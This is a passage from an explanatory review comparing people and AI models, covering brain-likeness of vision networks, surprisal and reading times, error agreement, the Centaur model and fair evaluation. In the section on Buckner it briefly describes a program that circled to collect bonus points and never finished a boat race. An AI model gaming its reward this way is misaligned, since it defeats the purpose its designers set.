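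The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Linsley's group acknowledged in an earlier paper, *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023), that larger networks capture many aspects of primate behaviour better. Both groups find that neural fit stops improving, but they differ on whether it then falls. Later evidence favours a plateau. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) compared networks with eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, made with electrodes, brain scanners and sensors on or near the scalp. Fit levelled off in all eight, and networks they had not used to draw the curves followed the same pattern.

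Accurate networks can also become more brain-like with different training. In harmonization, a method Thomas Fel and colleagues introduced in 2022, a network learns to label pictures and to rely on the parts that people highlighted. Linsley and colleagues report that this also helped networks predict the activity of inferotemporal neurons, which was not part of their training. Gokce and colleagues trained networks directly on brain recordings and found moderate gains on most datasets, including ones not used in training. Training for accuracy alone, however, no longer seems to make networks more brain-like.

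### Surprisal and reading time

People read predictable words faster. To study this, psychologists need to know how predictable each word is. They can ask people to complete a sentence such as "I purchased a ___", but comparing two unlikely words, such as "banana" and "cassowary", might take millions of participants. A language model gives a probability for every word, and researchers use these probabilities to calculate surprisal.

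If each bit of surprisal added 4 milliseconds of reading time, a word with a probability of 1/8 (3 bits) would add 12 milliseconds, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 (10 bits) would add 40. Researchers first predict reading times from simpler properties, such as word length, and then measure how much surprisal improves the prediction. The greater the improvement, the better the model's expectations match those of readers. Reading times have no right or wrong answers, so the match concerns which words slow people down.

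Until about 2022, models that predicted the next word better also fit reading times better. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) describes how this reversed with larger models. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared five models from one series and eight from another on two sets of reading times. In both series, fit got steadily worse as the models got better at predicting text. The title of *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) indicates that the problem extends beyond eye movements and key presses to brain imaging.

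Large models may fail to predict some reading times because they can predict words that readers can't. In "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Tupelo", a large model may give "Tupelo" a probability of 90%, which at 4 milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of less than a millisecond. A reader who doesn't know where Elvis was born will slow down more than that. Oh and Schuler found that large models underestimated reading times for names and overestimated them for function words, such as "would" and "but". The two errors are probably connected, because the analysis uses the same number of milliseconds per bit for all words. If names get too little surprisal, that number may rise to compensate, which makes the predictions for other words too high.

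### Too much memory, or the wrong statistics?

Oh and Linzen blame two kinds of memory. The first is long-term memory. By the age of 12, a typical English-speaking child has heard or read at most 100 million words, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on up to 15 trillion. Models can also memorize a passage after a handful of exposures. They therefore store facts, idioms and whole documents that most readers don't know.

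The second is short-term memory. A transformer has access to every earlier word in a long text, so it can predict the name of a minor character whom a reader of the novel has forgotten. When a passage repeats, models predict the repeated words with probabilities near one. People read the passage faster the second time, but not as fast as they would if they remembered it word for word. Large models also underpredict the difficulty people have with sentences such as "The old man the boat", which readers first take to be about an old man. This is possibly because a model can keep several readings open at once.

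If memory is the problem, weakening it should help, and several studies suggest that it does. Models fit reading times better when researchers make them give more weight to recent words or show them only the last few. In another study, some training on biology and physics textbooks made a model better at predicting how experts in those fields read, but too much made it worse.

These results do not show that memory is the only or main cause. Large models also learn to predict rare words much better than people can, whether or not those words involve facts. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) favours a simpler account, in which reading times mostly follow how often words and short sequences of words occur. It cites evidence that adding the frequencies of single words and word pairs to the analysis helps more as the language model gets better, which means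 that better models' predictions increasingly lack something that simple counts capture. A reader who forgets earlier words quickly would also rely on short sequences, so both accounts could be partly right.

Another suspicion was that large models had already seen the test passages in training. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) cites work that removed such overlaps and still found the effect.

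The amount of training data is easier to study because researchers can test the same model at different stages. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, found that most models of contemporary size predicted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, then got worse. That is very little for a language model but more than ten times what a 12-year-old has heard or read. Limiting a model to the amount of text a person encounters might therefore end training before its predictions are best, at least with current methods. Very small models predicted reading times less well, so a model can also be too weak to predict human reading well.

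Oh and Linzen propose training models on at most 100 million words, removing facts that most readers don't know, or gradually limiting the models' access to earlier words. They also suggest changing the training objective. Standard training rewards only the exact next word, but a reader who doesn't know about Tupelo may still expect the name of a city. Giving partial credit for words with similar meanings could produce less specific, more human-like predictions. Raising the temperature, a simpler change that spreads probability over more words, has already improved the fit to human data.

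Nobody yet knows which of these changes addresses the real cause. Oh and Linzen acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from people reading ordinary newspaper articles and stories, where rare words, names and unfamiliar facts tend to occur together. They recommend asking readers what they know about a fact and then measuring how long they take to read a sentence about it. If people who know about Tupelo read the word as quickly as the model predicts and others don't, the case for long-term memory would be much stronger.

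### Humanity's First Exam

The silhouette and reading-time comparisons each cover one ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on a much wider range of simple tasks, including logic puzzles, sorting, counting objects in a picture and reading distorted text. Four people answered each of 315 original questions using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The models had no tools.

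| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and algorithms | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

Vision was the category where people did best and models did worst. Across 19 subcategories, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. With so few subcategories, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to −0.85.

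The human scores in the table cover all 315 questions, but the model scores cover only the 136 that remained after Kelly and colleagues removed 64 that too few people could solve and 115 with problems such as ambiguity. We therefore can't conclude from the table that people and models are equally good at vision. Kelly and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the categories.

The order may also depend on how they chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. Suppose that people find ordinary sums and ordinary pictures equally easy. A simple picture of overlapping mugs may be enough to make a model fail, but a text problem may have to be long and fiddly, and people make slips on such problems when they can't use a calculator. People would then do worse on the selected text problems than on the selected pictures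 because of how the questions were chosen.

Two results partly address these concerns. The five models used in writing the questions showed the same order of categories on all 315 questions, so removing questions probably didn't cause the reversal. But those models' failures had determined which questions were kept. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the questions were written, so the pattern is less likely to reflect quirks of those five models. Newer models may still share the five models' weaknesses, though, and people answered questions that had gone through the same selection.

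A comparison within the final 136 questions avoids the mismatch between the two sets. Models scored 89% on questions that all four people had solved and 93% on those that three of the four had solved. If people and models found the same questions hard, models should have scored higher on the first group. But the two groups differ by only one person's mistake on each question, which may have been a slip, so this is a weak test. The models did tend to fail the same questions as one another. For example, 15 of the 18 failed one version of a spatial problem, although the models did much better on three closely related versions.

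### When few errors are left

The most accurate model on Humanity's First Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra, correctly answered 97.8% of the 544 questions in the final test. At that rate, it would miss about three of the 136 questions that people also answered, which is too few to show much about whether a model misses the same questions people do.

Asking more questions would produce more errors, but unequal accuracy would still limit κ. For a person who gets 91% right and a model that gets 98%, κ can be at most 0.34. This limit can't explain most of the low values in the silhouette study, where models missed at least one image in seven, but it will matter more as models improve.

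Researchers can make the test harder, but the result then depends on how hard it is. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the distorted photographs from the 2021 comparison of people and image models. It grouped 65 kinds and levels of distortion, along with the undistorted pictures, by how much each lowered people's accuracy. There were too few errors to compare on nearly clear pictures, and people were guessing on the most distorted ones.

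In between, the ranking of model families depended on how distorted the pictures were. Vision transformers were usually more accurate than convolutional networks on clear pictures, but they agreed with people less on mildly distorted pictures and more on severely distorted ones. Models trained on both pictures and text, such as CLIP, did well at both levels. Xu and colleagues suggest that transformers depend less on fine texture, which severe distortion destroys, but they could not separate the effects of architecture from those of training. Each condition had only four participants. None of the models agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other, but this set did not include the newest closed models from the silhouette study.

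When models make few errors even on hard items, researchers can still compare what people and models base their correct answers on. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, had people and nine models from 2017 to 2025 describe 200 pictures, half of them film scenes with complex social behaviour. The newer models' descriptions were about as good as the best human ones, and most kinds of error had almost disappeared. The team then covered a third of each picture at a time to see which part mattered most to the description. Even the newer models sometimes depended on different parts than people did. The result for any one picture is rough because the cover had only three positions, but the method works even when a model makes no errors.

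## What a shared response pattern does and does not show

A model could match people on every measure of response pattern and still reach its answers by different steps. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with two sorting programs. Quicksort picks one entry, puts smaller entries before it and larger ones after it, and repeats this within each part. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Both produce the same sorted list from the same numbers, so nobody could tell from the output which program ran. They conclude that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies, where a strategy is the steps of a procedure, whether neurons or computer chips carry them out.

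Timing the two programs on ordered and shuffled lists would show that they work differently. The simplest version of Quicksort always picks the first entry as its pivot. If a list of 1,000 different numbers is already in order, this version makes 499,500 comparisons, while Mergesort makes fewer than 10,000. On shuffled lists the difference is much smaller.

### Whether the same strategy must produce the same errors

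Geirhos and colleagues also say that a κ of zero implies that two systems are not using the same strategy. This would be true of programs that receive the same input and carry out their steps without mistakes, as long as they get some items wrong, because two such programs with the same strategy would give the same answers. The inference is less certain for people, who sometimes make mistakes in carrying out a strategy and rarely receive quite the same input as a machine.

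Suppose two people use the same strategy, which always fails on 10 out of 100 items. On each of the other 90, each person has a 15% chance of a careless mistake. The expected κ between them is only about 0.36, even though they share a strategy. If the strategy did not always fail on any items and every error were careless, the expected κ would be 0. Even one person who took the test twice would then agree with their own earlier results no more than chance predicts.

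Differences in input can push κ below zero. For example, two proofreaders might work in the same way, except that one can't read small print and the other can't read faint print. If ten of 100 words are small and ten others are faint, each proofreader misses ten words and they share no errors, so κ is −0.11. The answer format can also create or remove agreement, as Qian and colleagues found when they changed how they converted networks' labels into answers.

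A low κ is therefore evidence against a shared strategy only if noise, input and format are unlikely to explain it. In the 2020 experiment, people agreed with one another well above chance, so slips had not erased the pattern in their errors. Testing the same people twice would measure the slips more directly. The networks' low accuracy and the conversion of their labels could still explain part of the gap. Elsewhere, Geirhos and colleagues say only that systems with the same strategy "can be expected to" make errors on the same items, which is easier to defend.

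### From a match to a mechanism

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the opposite inference, from a match to a shared mechanism. They find many papers that seem to rely on the following argument:

If a model correlates with human data, it does what people do.

This model correlates with human data.

Therefore, it does what people do.

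The argument is valid, but Guest and Martin think hardly anyone would defend its first premise. Researchers can defend the reverse, that a model which does what people do will correlate with human data. But it doesn't follow that a model which correlates with human data works as people do. That inference is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding that it has rained because the street is wet.

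Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other is digital inside. Taking the digital clock apart will teach you nothing about the gears in the other one. We can open both clocks to see how they work, but Guest and Martin note that nobody yet knows or agrees on what the brain's mechanisms are, so researchers have no agreed standard for calling a model's mechanism plausible.

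A match can still be evidence without being proof, and Guest and Martin say they do not advocate applying deductive rules to inductive problems. How strong the evidence is depends on how likely the match would have been anyway:

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | same strategy) / P(match | different strategies)

Suppose we think the odds of a shared strategy are 1 to 4. If a high κ has an 80% chance of occurring with a shared strategy and a 20% chance without one, finding it raises the odds to even. But if the model has learned to copy people's answers, a high κ might have an 80% chance of occurring with or without a shared strategy, and finding it would leave the odds at 1 to 4.

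Guest and Martin also object that researchers treat successes and failures differently. Researchers say that a network works like the brain when its responses correlate with people's, but if it calls a panda a gibbon, they say that it needs different training or a better design. This is sometimes reasonable, because a failure may come from a mismatched test, but a researcher who explains away every failure should not count every success as evidence that the network works like the brain.

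Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related criticism of vision research in 2022. Models are usually scored on how well they predict human or brain responses to fixed sets of pictures, in which many features occur together. A picture of a cat shows both its shape and its fur, so a network that uses only fur could predict the answers of people who use only shape. Bowers and colleagues want models to explain experiments that change one feature at a time, and they argue that networks account for almost none of what such experiments have found.

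Some commentators replied that a serious model of vision must be able to take any image as input, and that neural networks are the best models that can. Others took the article as a call to give up on networks. Bowers and colleagues denied that, but they rejected both the requirement and the claim that networks are the best models. The two sides' demands are compatible in practice, because a network that accepts any image can also be tested in a controlled experiment, as networks were with cue conflict pictures, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

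### A model trained on people's choices

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may reproduce human patterns by imitation. Centaur, the model whose entropies predicted response times, also learned from people's choices in experiments. Marcel Binz and colleagues made it by further training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a dataset called Psych-101. According to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, Psych-101 contains more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. In one of these, The New York Times (2025) reports, volunteers steered a spaceship in search of treasure.

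The preprint *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024) tested the Centaur model on people whose data were not used to train it. Centaur predicted their choices better than specialized cognitive models in almost every experiment. When it played a game with two slot machines on its own, its mix of strategies also resembled the mix found among people. The version published in *Nature* in 2025 describes the work as a step towards a unified theory of cognition.

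Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage in predicting people's choices comes from patterns in the order of those choices. If someone picks the same slot machine as last time on 80% of trials, a model that always predicts a repeat will be right on 80% of trials without knowing what either machine pays. They found that Centaur beat the cognitive models even without any task in its prompt, and did worse than them on some other tasks when it could not see earlier choices.

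Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur further on the four tasks it had predicted best. In one, people decide whether to plant trees in two gardens and learn which kind grows best in each. Liu and Ding changed Centaur's input in three ways and measured the surprisal it assigned to people's actual choices.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the cognitive models |
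|---|---|
| No instructions, but a record of each round | 4 of 4 |
| The record, with an instruction always to answer "J" | 4 of 4 |
| Only the sequence of choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The first two rows are weak evidence for this. The record of the garden task still includes a description of each tree and the points the choice earned, which is enough to work out most of the task. And the person in the record did not always press J, so a good predictor of that person should ignore the instruction. The third row is stronger evidence, because a bare list of choices gives no information about what the choices were about. But Centaur did significantly better with the original input than with any of the altered ones, so it was using some information about the task. People also do tend to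 repeat their choices, and a cognitive model that leaves this out is easy to outperform.

Predicting a person's next choice is also easier than behaving like a person from start to finish, because in prediction the model receives the person's actual choice after every round. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) evaluates the two abilities separately and concludes that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

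Bowers and others make the broadest criticism in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They argue that Centaur has not faced severe tests, that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when a researcher changes an experiment slightly, and that even perfect predictions would not explain anything. As examples of implausible behavior, Science (2025) mentions that Centaur recalls far too many digits and responds with superhuman reaction times. A cognitive model with a limited short-term memory could not recall that many digits, however poorly it predicted choices elsewhere.

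*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the third point more sharply, arguing that Centaur proposes no mechanisms of cognition and that this kind of model could fit data from any source, human or not. The Centaur preprint reports that the model failed to predict non-human behaviour, so it learned something particular to people. But this does not answer the objection, because a model trained the same way on non-human data might have predicted that data just as well.

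Binz's team does not seem to have published a formal reply. Live Science asked the team about Liu and Ding's results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* but had received no answer by publication. However, Binz concedes part of the criticism in a grant proposal, *MIDAS*. He describes what appears to be Centaur as a black box, "useful for many applications, but not explanatory in itself", and proposes to build explanatory models.

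The *Nature* article already contained an example of how a black box might help. In one experiment, people chose between two products that four experts had rated, some experts being more reliable than others. Another language model generated a rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. The researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In those cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers changed the rule to weigh both considerations, and it then predicted choices about as well as Centaur. The explanation is in the rule, which anyone can read and test, and Centaur only helped to show where the first version was wrong.

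*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) automates more of this work. AI agents developed theories using 50 experiments, each with 25 synthetic participants simulated by Centaur. The study then tested the theories against human data from ten experiments that the agents had not seen, and found that such theories can generalize to people.

Shah and Varma (2025), in *The potential*, defend a more modest use of language models, which is to predict what people will do. They hold that prediction matters more than explanation, and that a model can justifiably be used this way if its performance profile matches people's. Success on many tasks would then give confidence about the next one. This is reasonable when the next task resembles the earlier ones, but the digit results show that a model can do well on 160 experiments and fail on a simple new one. Shah and Varma also warn about distant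 links between a model's outputs and an experimenter's measurements, such as treating the similarity of two numbers inside a model as a measure of the time a person takes to compare them.

### Tests that imitation should not pass

New items are the simplest control. A lookup table of people's answers would have a κ of 1 on old items but no answers for new ones. But new items of a familiar kind are not enough for a model like Centaur, because the habit of repeating choices carries over to them. Researchers can also alter the task so that the habit and the human strategy lead to different answers. For example, they could swap the payoffs of two slot machines halfway through, unannounced. People who learn from rewards will eventually switch, while a model that only repeats choices will not. The model has to play by itself in this test, because a record of human choices would reveal the switch.

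Another control is to choose items on which the models disagree. If two networks both recognize every ordinary handwritten digit, ordinary digits can't show which works more like a person. In 2020, Tal Golan, Prashant Raju and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had a computer adjust images until different networks classified them differently, for example one as a 3 and another as a 7. They called these images controversial stimuli and asked people how likely each one was to show each digit. They did the same with small pictures of objects.

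Networks that had learned what the images in each set look like predicted people's judgments better than networks that had only learned to label them. For digits, the best model tried to reconstruct the image as each possible digit and compared the results. None of the models fully explained people's answers. The method can rule out a model that would have matched the best one on ordinary images. However, it only identifies the best of the models tested, and it uses images unlike anything people normally see.

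Researchers can also look inside a model, which is easier than studying the brain. They may find a pattern of activity that represents, say, the number of letters counted so far. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, point out that such a pattern can exist without contributing much to what the network does. Researchers should therefore change the activity and see whether the answers change as predicted. If they do, that establishes only how the model works. Researchers must still test the corresponding prediction about people before concluding that people work the same way.

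### Failures that say little about ability

A match can make a model look more human than it is, but a mismatch can also mislead by making the model look less able. Millière and Rathkopf say researchers of human psychology worry about both mistakes, while those who study language models often treat a failure as proof that an ability is missing. They call this auxiliary oversight. It includes ignoring a test's extra demands, as in the dispute over grammar questions, but they also describe two other causes of failure.

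A model can answer wrongly because it has done too little computation. In one test, an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few repetitions the model preferred "jars", but after more it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer, although its knowledge had not changed.

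Interference inside a network can also keep an ability from showing in its answers. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied small networks learning modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The networks first memorized the training examples. They then developed a general method, but their answers to new problems stayed poor until the memorized answers faded. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the method counts as an ability even before it controls the answers, because it is a separate mechanism that researchers can isolate. That is a good reason to say that the network contains the method, but someone who needs correct sums still can't rely on the network at that stage.

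Millière and Rathkopf also criticize mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a strategy unlike ours can't be real competence. Suppose a model has learned a general way to add that differs from the one people use. The model would be wrong as a theory of human arithmetic, but it can still add. In an earlier version of the article, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast such a model with a table of memorized sums. A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and makes no errors within that range, but it can't add 1,000 and 1. By this standard, competence depends on how far a method generalizes, which researchers can test without knowing how people add.

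### An inflated picture of people

A comparison can also be unfair because researchers overestimate people. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) uses the term "anthropofabulation" for cases where critics define an ability by human standards and then exaggerate how well people meet them. Buckner applies the idea to four criticisms of neural networks: that they need too much data, misclassify adversarial images, can't be understood, and exploit loopholes in their rewards.

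The criticism that models need far more data than humans depends on how one counts. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played over 100 million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. An infant who seems to learn about a new toy from a single example may handle it for ten minutes, and vision takes in some ten to twelve images per second, or about 6,000 to 7,200 in that time. Buckner adds that the brain replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming, and arrives at tens of thousands of training examples. His estimate seems generous, since successive views of a toy are nearly identical and replaying a memory adds no new observations, but it does show that "one example" is the wrong count. The gap in Go is harder to close this way, because each of Lee's games would have to count as at least 2,000.

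Buckner compares a program that exploited a loophole in a boat race with people who exploited one in the video game *Fallout 4*. The program was supposed to win the race, but it steered in circles to collect bonus points and never finished. Some *Fallout 4* players spent twelve hours building and dismantling statues of a baseball player because each one earned a little experience. Nobody concludes that these players failed to understand the game, so Buckner thinks we should not conclude it about the program from its behaviour alone. However, the players could presumably have explained what the game was meant to be about, while the program's behaviour does not show that it represented the race at all.

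People, like models, do not always explain their own choices reliably. In experiments on choice blindness, people pick one of two options, and the experimenter secretly hands them the other. Most then explain why they chose it, often without noticing the switch. This is a problem for tests like Mitchell's grid puzzles, which ask people and models to state the rule they used. A correct statement shows that a person or model can describe the rule, but not that they followed it.

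Buckner's reply on adversarial images is weaker now than it was in 2021 because it relies on Zhou and Firestone's finding that people can often guess a network's labels, and much of that agreement disappears when the wrong options are harder to rule out. Buckner also cites evidence that networks trained only on adversarial images can classify ordinary ones, which suggests that the networks respond to real, useful features that people don't notice. If so, the networks' labels are not simply mistakes, but the networks still process images differently from people.

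Buckner argues that these four criticisms don't prove a fundamental difference between people and machines, because people have versions of the same faults. He does not claim that shared weaknesses prove a shared mechanism, an inference that would repeat the error Guest and Martin describe. He also warns against putting words such as "genuine" and "real" in front of "learning" or "intelligence", since a critic can redefine those words whenever a machine passes a test.

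### When an excuse can be wrong

A model's defenders could excuse any failure by blaming extra demands, too little computation or interference, just as they could by endlessly searching for a better prompt. They can change the criteria for success as easily as critics can.

Millière and Rathkopf say that an auxiliary demand must lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. Their discussion of letter puzzles shows how one might check these conditions. In such a puzzle, the solver sees ABC become ABE and has to change MNO in the same way, to MNQ. In 2023, Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models could match or beat average human performance on puzzles of this kind. In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave models a reordered alphabet in the prompt, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lack a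 general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new version requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, and that models do this badly without tools.

The reply can be tested. If it is right, models should improve when the prompt numbers the letters or when they can use a program to count. Accuracy should drop less on puzzles that require moving one place than on puzzles that require moving five. Models that fail a separate counting test should do worst on the puzzles. If numbering the letters makes no difference, counting was not the obstacle, and the defender needs to find another explanation or accept that the models lack the ability.

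Help given to a model must not supply a shortcut, as examples in a prompt sometimes do. If every answer requires moving the last letter two places, a model given the numbered version could add two to the last number, so the test also needs puzzles with other rules. People should get the numbered version too, because it may help them just as much.

Researchers can further limit excuses by deciding before the test what kinds of help to try and what result would count as a failure. If the help works, the result supports only a claim about what the model can do with that help. A model that solves the reordered puzzles when the letters are numbered may be able to reason by analogy, but unlike people, it still can't solve them without the numbers.
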